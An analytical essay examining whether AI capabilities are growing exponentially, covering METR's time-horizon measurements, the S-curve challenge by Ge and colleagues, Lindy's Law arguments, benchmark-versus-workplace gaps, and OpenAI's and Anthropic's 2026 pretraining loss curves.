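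They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which the growth of its compute slows from about 2028. Models would first complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the earlier trend had continued. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the growth rate halves, a milestone that was one year away arrives a year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late.

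The result depends heavily on the assumption that experiments, not people, limit progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more compute. If labour also matters and keeps growing, a slowdown in compute growth slows progress less.

Better algorithms do the most to offset the limits on computing power. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of a given amount of compute by about 3.5 a year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about six. Over three years, these rates compound to factors of 43 and 216. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would then match one trained with between 4 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ operations using 2023 methods. This may be how Claude models advanced the frontier with such small training runs.

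It is less clear whether algorithms would keep improving at that pace if compute grew more slowly. Suppose compute growth falls from fivefold to twofold a year. If algorithms still improve 3.5-fold a year, the combined effect grows sevenfold, down from 17.5-fold. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithms improve 1.7-fold a year and the combined effect grows 3.4-fold.

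In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses the possibility that some of the measured progress in algorithms comes from the growth of compute, and would shrink if training runs stopped getting larger. Many new methods bring little or no benefit in small runs but a large benefit in big ones. Davidson thinks the effect is small when companies measure progress every few months, as he guesses they do, and he has asked them to publish the data that would settle the question.

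## The length of tasks AI can do: exponential or S-curve

AI ability has no natural unit, so METR measures it by how long people need for the tasks that a model can complete. This measure, called the time horizon, has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that the curve's inflection point had already passed. METR's next results were far above that curve.

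### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They gave people and models the same 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Some take a person seconds and others more than eight hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of skilled contractors' times on successful timed attempts. METR uses an expert's estimate when there are no reliable timings.

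Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, METR fits a curve for the probability of success, p:

p = 1 / (1 + (m/h)^β)

Here m is the number of minutes a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when m equals h. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length. But it describes a single model, so it does not show whether progress over the years follows an S-curve.

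A time horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knew the code would often be quicker.

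### The trend up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which describes the revision.

| Period | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
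|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR did not retest the models from before 2023. Recent growth was already faster with the old tasks, and the new tasks made it look faster still. The new tasks steepened the line by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 near its start, from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and raising GPT-5's near its end, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks.

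METR revised the measure again in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. This is longer than the 89 days in the January revision, but the two figures rest on different tasks, so the difference is weak evidence of a slowdown. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress on tasks that a program can check was still exponential.

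### Why test scores flatten

The score on most AI tests is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. This score cannot exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow eventually, even if models keep improving as fast as before.

METR's formula shows how this happens. If the time horizon grows exponentially from h₀ at a rate r, then h = h₀ exp(rt), and the success rate on tasks of length m is

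p = 1 / (1 + (m/h₀)^β exp(−βrt))

This is the logistic equation's solution from the first section, with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of βr. Exponential growth in time horizons therefore produces a perfect S-curve in test scores. The table shows two imaginary tests, one of one-hour tasks and one of 16-hour tasks, with β set to 1.

| Time horizon | Score on one-hour tasks | Score on 16-hour tasks |
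|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20% | 2% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 80% | 20% |
| 16 hours | 94% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 98% | 80% |

The horizon quadruples at every step. On the first test, progress seems fastest when the horizon reaches one hour and nearly over at 16 hours. On the second test, it is fastest at 16 hours. So the date of an inflection point depends on the units used to measure progress, and an exponential curve plotted in minutes has no inflection point.

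### How METR ran out of tasks

A time horizon has no mathematical ceiling, but METR can measure it only with tasks that the model often fails, and by early 2026 METR had few such tasks left. People had completed timed attempts at only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the others were estimates.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the test was nearly saturated. At the time, METR's collection had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

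METR (2026) found in a March research note that the choice of statistical method also matters more when few difficult tasks remain. Correcting one mistake in the calculation lowered recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR judged the advance roughly on trend, partly from information Anthropic supplied. If METR had instead plotted the longest horizon its tasks could measure, the chart would have flattened like an S-curve because of the test's limit.

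### An S-curve with its inflection in June 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, published their challenge to the exponential trend on 9 February. They took the 15 models that METR had classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. To the horizons of these models they fitted a logistic curve:

h = γ / (1 + exp(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

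Here d is a model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and position of the curve. The estimated inflection point was 6 June 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also considered an S-curve, but reported an inflection point far in the future.

A logistic curve reaches its inflection at half its ceiling. METR measured horizons of 94 and 109 minutes for o3 and Grok 4, the models released just before and after the inflection date, so this curve should level off at roughly 200 minutes.

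The data showed some sign of a slowdown. The table lists four of the models from 2025, with the horizons METR had estimated using its old tasks.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Minutes added per 30 days | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February | 56 minutes | | |
| o3 | April | 94 minutes | 22 | 68 days |
| GPT-5 | August | 138 minutes | 12 | 204 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November | 173 minutes | 10 | 319 days |

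METR's estimates were too uncertain to show that the horizon had passed the midpoint of a logistic curve. Both the minutes added and the growth rate fell after April, as they would past the midpoint, but the 95% interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes. The true doubling time in the last row could have been much shorter, or the horizon might not have grown at all.

On 19 December 2025, a month after adding GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its chart, METR added Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes. That was well above the S-curve's ceiling, though the interval was again very wide, from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The paper by Ge and colleagues is dated seven weeks after METR published this estimate, but does not include the model.

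### Why the S-curve fitted so well

Ge and colleagues compared curves by their mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predicted and estimated horizons. They measured these differences in minutes:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential curve | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 |
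| Two-part model, exponential curves | 2,875 |

This measure gives almost all the weight to the last few models and very little to those from the first six years. GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes, and a curve that predicted only a tenth of that would add 24 to the total of squared errors. A curve that was 10% off for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would add 299. METR's exponential curve has a total squared error of about 5,100 across all 15 models, and a 71-minute error on the latest model alone would add that much.

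METR measures errors on a log scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. This suits a quantity that has grown from seconds to hours better than measuring errors in minutes, because it uses the whole record. On this scale, METR's exponential line explains 98% of the variation in the data. Errors can also reasonably be measured in minutes, but the answer then depends on the few months in which growth appeared to slow.

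The comparison also favours the single S-curve because Ge and colleagues chose its constants to minimise this error, while METR chose its line to minimise errors on the log scale. What a model is fitted to can change its error greatly. The two-part exponential model can match METR's curve as closely as one likes, so it could have had an error near 340. Its actual error was more than eight times that, because the researchers had fitted it to the models' passes and fails on individual tasks.

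All of these errors are also in-sample, meaning the researchers tested the curves on the data they had used to fit them. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and call the comparison between different kinds of model unfair. They say they fitted the single S-curve mainly to find the inflection point rather than to make accurate forecasts. But an inflection date from such a fit is also uncertain, for the reasons given in the section on epidemics.

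### Base ability and reasoning

Their second model offers an explanation for a slowdown. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before answering. Ge and colleagues treat reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies the ability of the underlying model:

h = γ₁ × b(d) × (1 + γ₂ × r(d))

The function b describes base ability and r describes reasoning, which is set to zero for older models. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. When both functions are S-curves, base ability reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning reaches its own on 6 June 2026. In this account, progress continued because reasoning was introduced just as base ability had begun to level off, and another breakthrough would be needed once reasoning levelled off too.

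The data ended more than six months before the second inflection date, so that date is especially uncertain.

Ge and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simplified version, in which ability is the product of k S-curves with inflection points spaced α apart:

f(x) = Π 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − iα))), with i from 1 to k

They describe the result as exponential growth that continues until the last inflection, with a falling exponent, and then a plateau. Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives the growth rate at time x:

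Σ 1 / (1 + exp(x − iα))

Every term falls as x increases, so the growth rate always falls. It starts near k and drops by about 1 each time the process passes an inflection point. With two components and α = 4, for example, the rate is 1.98 at time 0, 1.48 at the first inflection, 0.52 at the second and 0.02 four units later. Growth in the middle therefore lacks the constant rate of an exponential, and the curve bends downwards throughout on a log scale.

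In METR's data, growth has instead been faster since 2024 than before. The fitted two-part model can reproduce this speed-up because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning have almost no effect at first and become important later. The theorem leaves out the "1 +", so it does not describe the model that Ge and colleagues fitted. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of technologies, whereas in the section on aircraft and chips, growth continued through overlapping S-curves because new technologies kept arriving.

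### What happened next

On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. The model's estimated task length, 12 hours, was more than three times the S-curve's ceiling, and even the lower end of the estimate's interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the change raised the estimates for recent models by at most 55%, far too little to explain the gap.

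The two-part model has to be tested separately because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential curve until about 3 July 2026 and levels off only afterwards. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, they would have reached about six and a half hours by that date. Opus 4.6's horizon was already almost twice that long in February, so progress was faster than either curve predicted. The November update, more than four months after the forecasts diverge, still found exponential growth on checkable tasks.

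People who expected exponential growth also guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40. By March Cotra expected more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

Ge and colleagues can reply that they made no forecast. They wrote that their goal was "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts of exponential growth", and called continued exponential growth plausible. They have a good case that these forecasts are fragile. METR itself says that with data from only the left side of an S-curve, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The forum post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes a similar point about growth curves in general.

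However, the paper's abstract goes further, saying that the data do not support exponential growth even in the shorter term, and its conclusion describes progress as plateauing or possibly linear. The researchers gave the version for the ICML machine-learning conference a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but kept the statement that they were not making a rigorous forecast. The fact that an S-curve fits the data makes exponential growth uncertain, but it doesn't show that the growth has ended.

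### Testing curves on data they have not seen

A better comparison tests the curves on data they were not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to the early part of each series and used them to predict later values. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process until the data ran out. For METR's time horizons, the first round used data up to January 2024. The main score was the average prediction error over the six months after each round's cutoff.

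They applied the test to four measures of ability:

| Measure | What it covers | Faster than a straight line? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many tests combined on one scale | Yes |
| METR's time horizon, on a log scale | Mainly software tasks | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics tests | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning problems | No |

Across the first three, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This supports Ge and colleagues' idea that reasoning was a distinct technology, but the data showed no sign that its contribution was running out by April 2026. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test left unclear how fast growth was speeding up.

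WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not focused their training on these conditions, which may explain the steady pace. But the test had little chance of detecting a change, because there was only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

None of the eight curves levels off. The slowest-growing is a straight line, which means exponential growth in time horizons. Two others are kinds of broken or separate lines, which could in principle have become less steep, and the remaining five can only stay straight or bend upwards. The test gives good evidence that progress had accelerated by early 2026, but it did not compare acceleration with an S-curve.

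The three measures that accelerated also consist mainly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which suits them to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### Should an unexplained trend last as long again?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first among premature predictions of an S-curve, ahead of forecasts for solar power and birth rates. He agrees that every exponential trend must end, and that the best way to predict when is to understand what causes the trend. For a trend that no one understands, he recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that it will probably last about as long again as it already has.

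The rule follows from an assumption about timing. Suppose that someone looks at a trend at a random moment of its life. If it has lasted a years so far and will last T in total, the share already over, a/T, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within the next s years if T is less than a + s, which means that a/T is more than a/(a + s). The probability of this is

1 − a/(a + s)

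Alexander dates the trend in AI from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that it ends within two years is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. The chance reaches one half when s equals a, so the median is another seven years.

The result depends on the starting date and on what "about as long again" means. Alexander says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but with this formula the average is infinite, because a few trends last an extremely long time. He also says he does not know what the underlying assumption, a Pareto distribution, would mean for AI. A different Pareto distribution, with an average of seven more years, gives the trend a (7/9)² chance of lasting at least two more years. The table compares these versions with two other starting dates.

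| Assumption | Chance of ending within two years | Median time left |
|---|---|---|
| Trend began in 2019 | 22% | 7 years |
| Trend began in 2017, with the transformer, the design behind GPT models | 18% | 9 years |
| Trend began in 2024, when growth sped up | 50% | 2 years |
| Began in 2019, seven more years on average | 40% | 2.9 years |

The third row may be closest to Alexander's wording, because he counts from the last time a trend changed shape. The 50% is the chance of any change in shape, including another acceleration, not just a slowdown.

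A more serious difficulty, suggested by Sandberg and colleagues' work on S-curves, is that someone who knows nothing about the cause of a trend can apply the same rule to its level instead of its duration and get a very different answer. Applied to the level, the rule gives the standard guess they cite for an unknown ceiling, which is twice the current level. The chance that the ceiling is less than x times the current level is then 1 − 1/x. At a doubling time of 196 days, time horizons grow 13-fold in two years, so the chance of reaching the ceiling by then is 92%, compared with Alexander's 22%. The median time left is one doubling, or about six and a half months.

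There is a reason to prefer time: a trend that grows exponentially for seven years spends most of that time far below its final level, so at a random date the ceiling will usually be much higher than twice the current level. But people tend to notice a trend once it has become large, so the date they look is not random and is more likely to fall in the later part of the trend.

The rule is also a poor substitute for evidence about causes. By 1965 the aircraft speed record had been rising for 59 years, so the rule would have given only a 16% chance that it would stop rising within 11 years. It did stop, which does not refute the rule, but someone who knew the causes could have made a better forecast. For AI, the model by Whitfill and colleagues links time horizons to computing power, whose growth may slow from about 2028. Alexander's argument is most useful against people who predict an imminent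 plateau without naming a cause.

### Is human time a good yardstick?

A smooth trend in time horizons reveals less about AI ability if the relationship between human time and difficulty changes with task length. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount whenever human time doubles. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) instead estimates this relationship from the data, using METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 AI models. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI.

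Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series whose ability improved at a steady pace would move quickly through the flat range and then appear to slow down. The choice of measure could thus create an inflection even if the pace of research didn't change.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated ability directly and rescaled it, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons. But they found no reason for the relationship to stay the same for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the current limit of the data. Horizons would jump if it flattened again there and stall if it became steep.

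Errors in the human times affect individual horizons more than they affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain timings and for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

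Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down on a log scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled contractors, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and growth would seem slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

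Cotra asks whether the idea of a time horizon still makes sense for very long tasks. Several people can't easily split the work of fixing one bug, but a team can usually divide a project of several months into parts. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, and many long projects may partly resemble such a collection. If these projects could be divided perfectly, a model that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could finish projects of any size, so its time horizon would be infinite. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so precisely might take two months.

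### Benchmarks and everyday work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of what people do at work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises them as unrealistic. METR's November update includes tasks that require judgment, and the models did much worse on these. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

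*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their models complete real research tasks. The length of task that models can complete at an 80% success rate, when extrapolated from benchmarks, is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the roughly 12 minutes based on OpenAI's data and 177 times the roughly 9 minutes based on Google's.

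Naam inferred the benchmark time horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of measuring them directly, because METR's tasks had run out. Employees may also give models tasks that are impossible or badly described, which would lower the success rate at work.

Part of the gap may come from how the 80% horizon is estimated. METR derives the 50% and 80% horizons from the same two-constant curve (METR, 2026), so doing better on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon even if it is no less reliable on easy ones. The forum post on METR's trajectories argues that the published 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones reduce the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. If that also applies to Naam's extrapolations, a three- or fourfold gap would remain for the same models.

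A constant gap would leave the growth rate unchanged and delay each milestone by a fixed time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling the delay would be about a year and a half. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, but they suggest that AI may be improving exponentially on checkable tasks and more slowly at ordinary work.

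Hong (2026) reports a similar contrast in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which describes how Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff. None of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

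## Pretraining loss: slow progress followed by fast

Time horizons and most other tests measure finished AI models. Pretraining loss measures a model after only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between 2023 and late 2025, although its finished models improved quickly. In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but the finished models did not improve correspondingly faster.

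### How to calculate the loss

A language model reads text as tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. Given "I really like", the model assigns "chocolate" a probability p. The loss is the average of −ln p over all the tokens the model predicts.

Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.05. The three values of −ln p are 1.61, 0.69 and 3.00, and the loss is their average, 1.77. A better model that gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 1.54. The loss would be zero if the model were always certain of the right token, but no model can be, because the sentence could also have ended with "cheese". The loss therefore has a floor above zero, which corresponds to the ceiling of a growing quantity.

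Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity. Perplexity is exp(loss), the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as unsure. A loss of 0.76 means a perplexity of about 2.1. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, treats prediction and compression as equivalent, because a program can store text in less space if it can predict what comes next. A million tokens would take up about 1.43 million bits with a model whose loss is 0.99, and about 1.10 million with one whose loss is 0.76.

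### Scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls as a power of the compute used in training:

L = L₀ × (C/C₀)^(−0.05)

L₀ is the loss at a starting level of compute, C₀. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%, so a loss of 1.00 falls to 0.89 with ten times the compute, 0.79 with a hundred times and 0.71 with a thousand times. Over a short range, equal drops in loss therefore take roughly equal multiples of compute. If C₀ is one unit, the first drop takes 9 more units and the third takes 900.

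These returns diminish smoothly, without a sudden stop. If compute grows exponentially, the loss falls by the same percentage every year. The formula has no floor, so real losses must eventually fall more slowly than it predicts.

The formula also implies that a sevenfold speed-up is unusual. Loss depends on the logarithm of compute, so for loss to fall seven times as fast, the yearly growth factor of compute has to be raised to about the seventh power. A company that had been doubling its compute every year would need to increase it 128-fold every year instead. Better algorithms can supply part of this increase, since they have the same effect as extra compute.

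### The wall of late 2024

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, thought the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The next month, he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as people knew it would end. He compared its data to fossil fuel because there is only one internet. Responding to the wider debate, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said there was no wall.

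Figures OpenAI published two years later show that both were partly right. The table combines losses from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) with losses and capability scores from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token.

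| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 0.99 | 37% | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.91 | 40% | |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.904 | 40% | 127 |
| o1 (2024) | 0.904 | 40% | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.876 | 42% | 137 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 0.902 | 41% | 149 |
| An OpenAI model in 2026 | 0.76 | 47% | |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. The main difference is the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to turn o1 and o3 into reasoning models. The losses in the table are for the underlying models before that stage, so they do not include its effect. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

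GPT-4.5 shows that larger pretraining runs could still help. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time, and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. It had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher without being trained to reason. But o1 had already gained more than that through reinforcement learning, so although pretraining still worked, it was a worse use of a company's next dollar.

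Richard Foster's S-curves of technology, which have effort rather than time on the horizontal axis, fit this case well. The losses of GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3 seem to level off near 0.90 when plotted against release date. But GPT-4.5, released two months before o3, had a lower loss because OpenAI had put more effort into that run.

### OpenAI's 13 models

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models and one unreleased internal model, all measured on the same sample of its own computer code. Two days later, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the 13 models. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

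The first line covers a period of uneven progress. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but o3's, two years later, was only 0.008 lower than GPT-4's. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had changed little by GPT-5.2, almost three years after GPT-4, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

The factor of seven is also uncertain. METR puts it at about four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The later line covers less than a year, and METR used the same 13 points to choose the date of the break and to measure the slopes. With so few models after February, it is hard to tell a lasting change in the rate from a few large steps close together.

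### A backlog of research and computing power

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI fell behind in pretraining and then caught up. In the forum thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during the previous two years. By gw's account, OpenAI then fixed the problems and used its spare computing power for several larger runs, which may have overlapped. Outside estimates suggest that the largest runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left enough time. gw does not claim to be certain of this explanation, but considers it the one that others have to improve on.

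Measured by electrical capacity, OpenAI's compute roughly tripled every year between 2023 and 2025, a 9.5-fold increase in two years. As a rough test, if the company had held back its pretraining runs and then made them 9.5 times larger, the 2020 scaling law predicts that the loss would fall from 0.904 to 0.81, about two-thirds of the way to 0.76.

The effect of compute may be smaller, judging by GPT-4.5, which used ten times the compute of GPT-4 but lowered the loss by about 4%, not 11%. At that rate, a 9.5-fold increase would lower the loss only from 0.904 to 0.87, less than a quarter of the fall. The rest would have to come from better algorithms or better data, which the two years of research could have produced. Larger runs alone therefore probably don't explain the whole fall, but larger runs combined with delayed research could.

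Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, so most of the drop came with later models. If OpenAI had applied all of its stored research in one step, the largest drop should have come at the beginning. The timing fits better if OpenAI did a series of larger training runs, or if GPT-5.5 was a smaller model that used the new research to match GPT-4.5 at lower cost. Nvidia's newer systems may also have helped, because they connect 72 chips closely enough to run very large models at a reasonable price.

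### Better algorithms and help from AI

Algorithmic progress surely contributed. Kaplan's disclosure about the small training runs behind most 2026 Claude models suggests that it did at Anthropic. But it could explain the break only if it suddenly sped up or if OpenAI applied several years of it at once. In the second case, those years of progress are part of the backlog.

OpenAI could help separate the two explanations by plotting the same losses against training compute instead of time, a chart Raschka would like to see. If the new models lay on the same line as the old ones, larger runs would explain the fall. Points below that line would mean that OpenAI had learned to reach a lower loss with the same compute, though the chart would not show when researchers had made the improvements.

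AI may have found some of the advances in pretraining. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The largest effect of AI-conducted research on pretraining would then come after the change in February 2026, so such research is probably not the main cause of that change, although AI agents were already writing code for researchers by then.

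### The test text

A change in the measurement could also change the curve's shape. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code would exaggerate their general progress. He also suspected that the shape of OpenAI's chart might be an artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape.

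Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the type of text matters. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all dating from after the models' training data ended. The losses on the three kinds of text were strongly correlated, and his main result hardly changed when he switched between them. The objection about code is therefore probably minor, unless OpenAI's training shifted towards code much more sharply than these other developers' training did.

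OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 3% fewer tokens, an unchanged model's loss per token would rise by about 3%, which would hide a real improvement of almost 0.03. Loss would then have fallen more before 2026 than the chart shows, and GPT-4.5 would have gained more from its extra compute. The tokenizer change cannot have caused the fall in 2026, though, because it happened in 2024.

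### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December 2026, in response to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Each company measures loss on its own code, so we can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels.

Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggests that this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The speed-up ratio divides the new rate by the old one, so a company that has neglected pretraining will have a high ratio when it resumes, even if its new rate is ordinary.

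This is good evidence for the backlog explanation. It also shows that pretraining as a whole had not reached a plateau, since another company kept making progress while OpenAI's loss was flat. A backlog at OpenAI doesn't easily explain the milder speed-up at Anthropic. Something that affected both companies, such as better hardware, better algorithms or help from AI, may also have contributed.

### Why capability scores did not jump

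If loss measures something important about intelligence, a sudden fall in loss should show up in tests of finished models. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower. At that ratio, nine months of the new trend could have added about 40 points, though the ratio comes from just two models. By comparison, Ivanov cites an Epoch AI estimate that the best score on its index has been rising by 16.6 points a year.

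In a note of 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich reported that the expected jump did not appear in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. They suggest that a model's score depends both on how well its base model predicts text and on how effectively the finished model uses a long series of output tokens to reason and act. Both indexes let models use many output tokens, so scores can rise through better use of those tokens while the loss stays flat.

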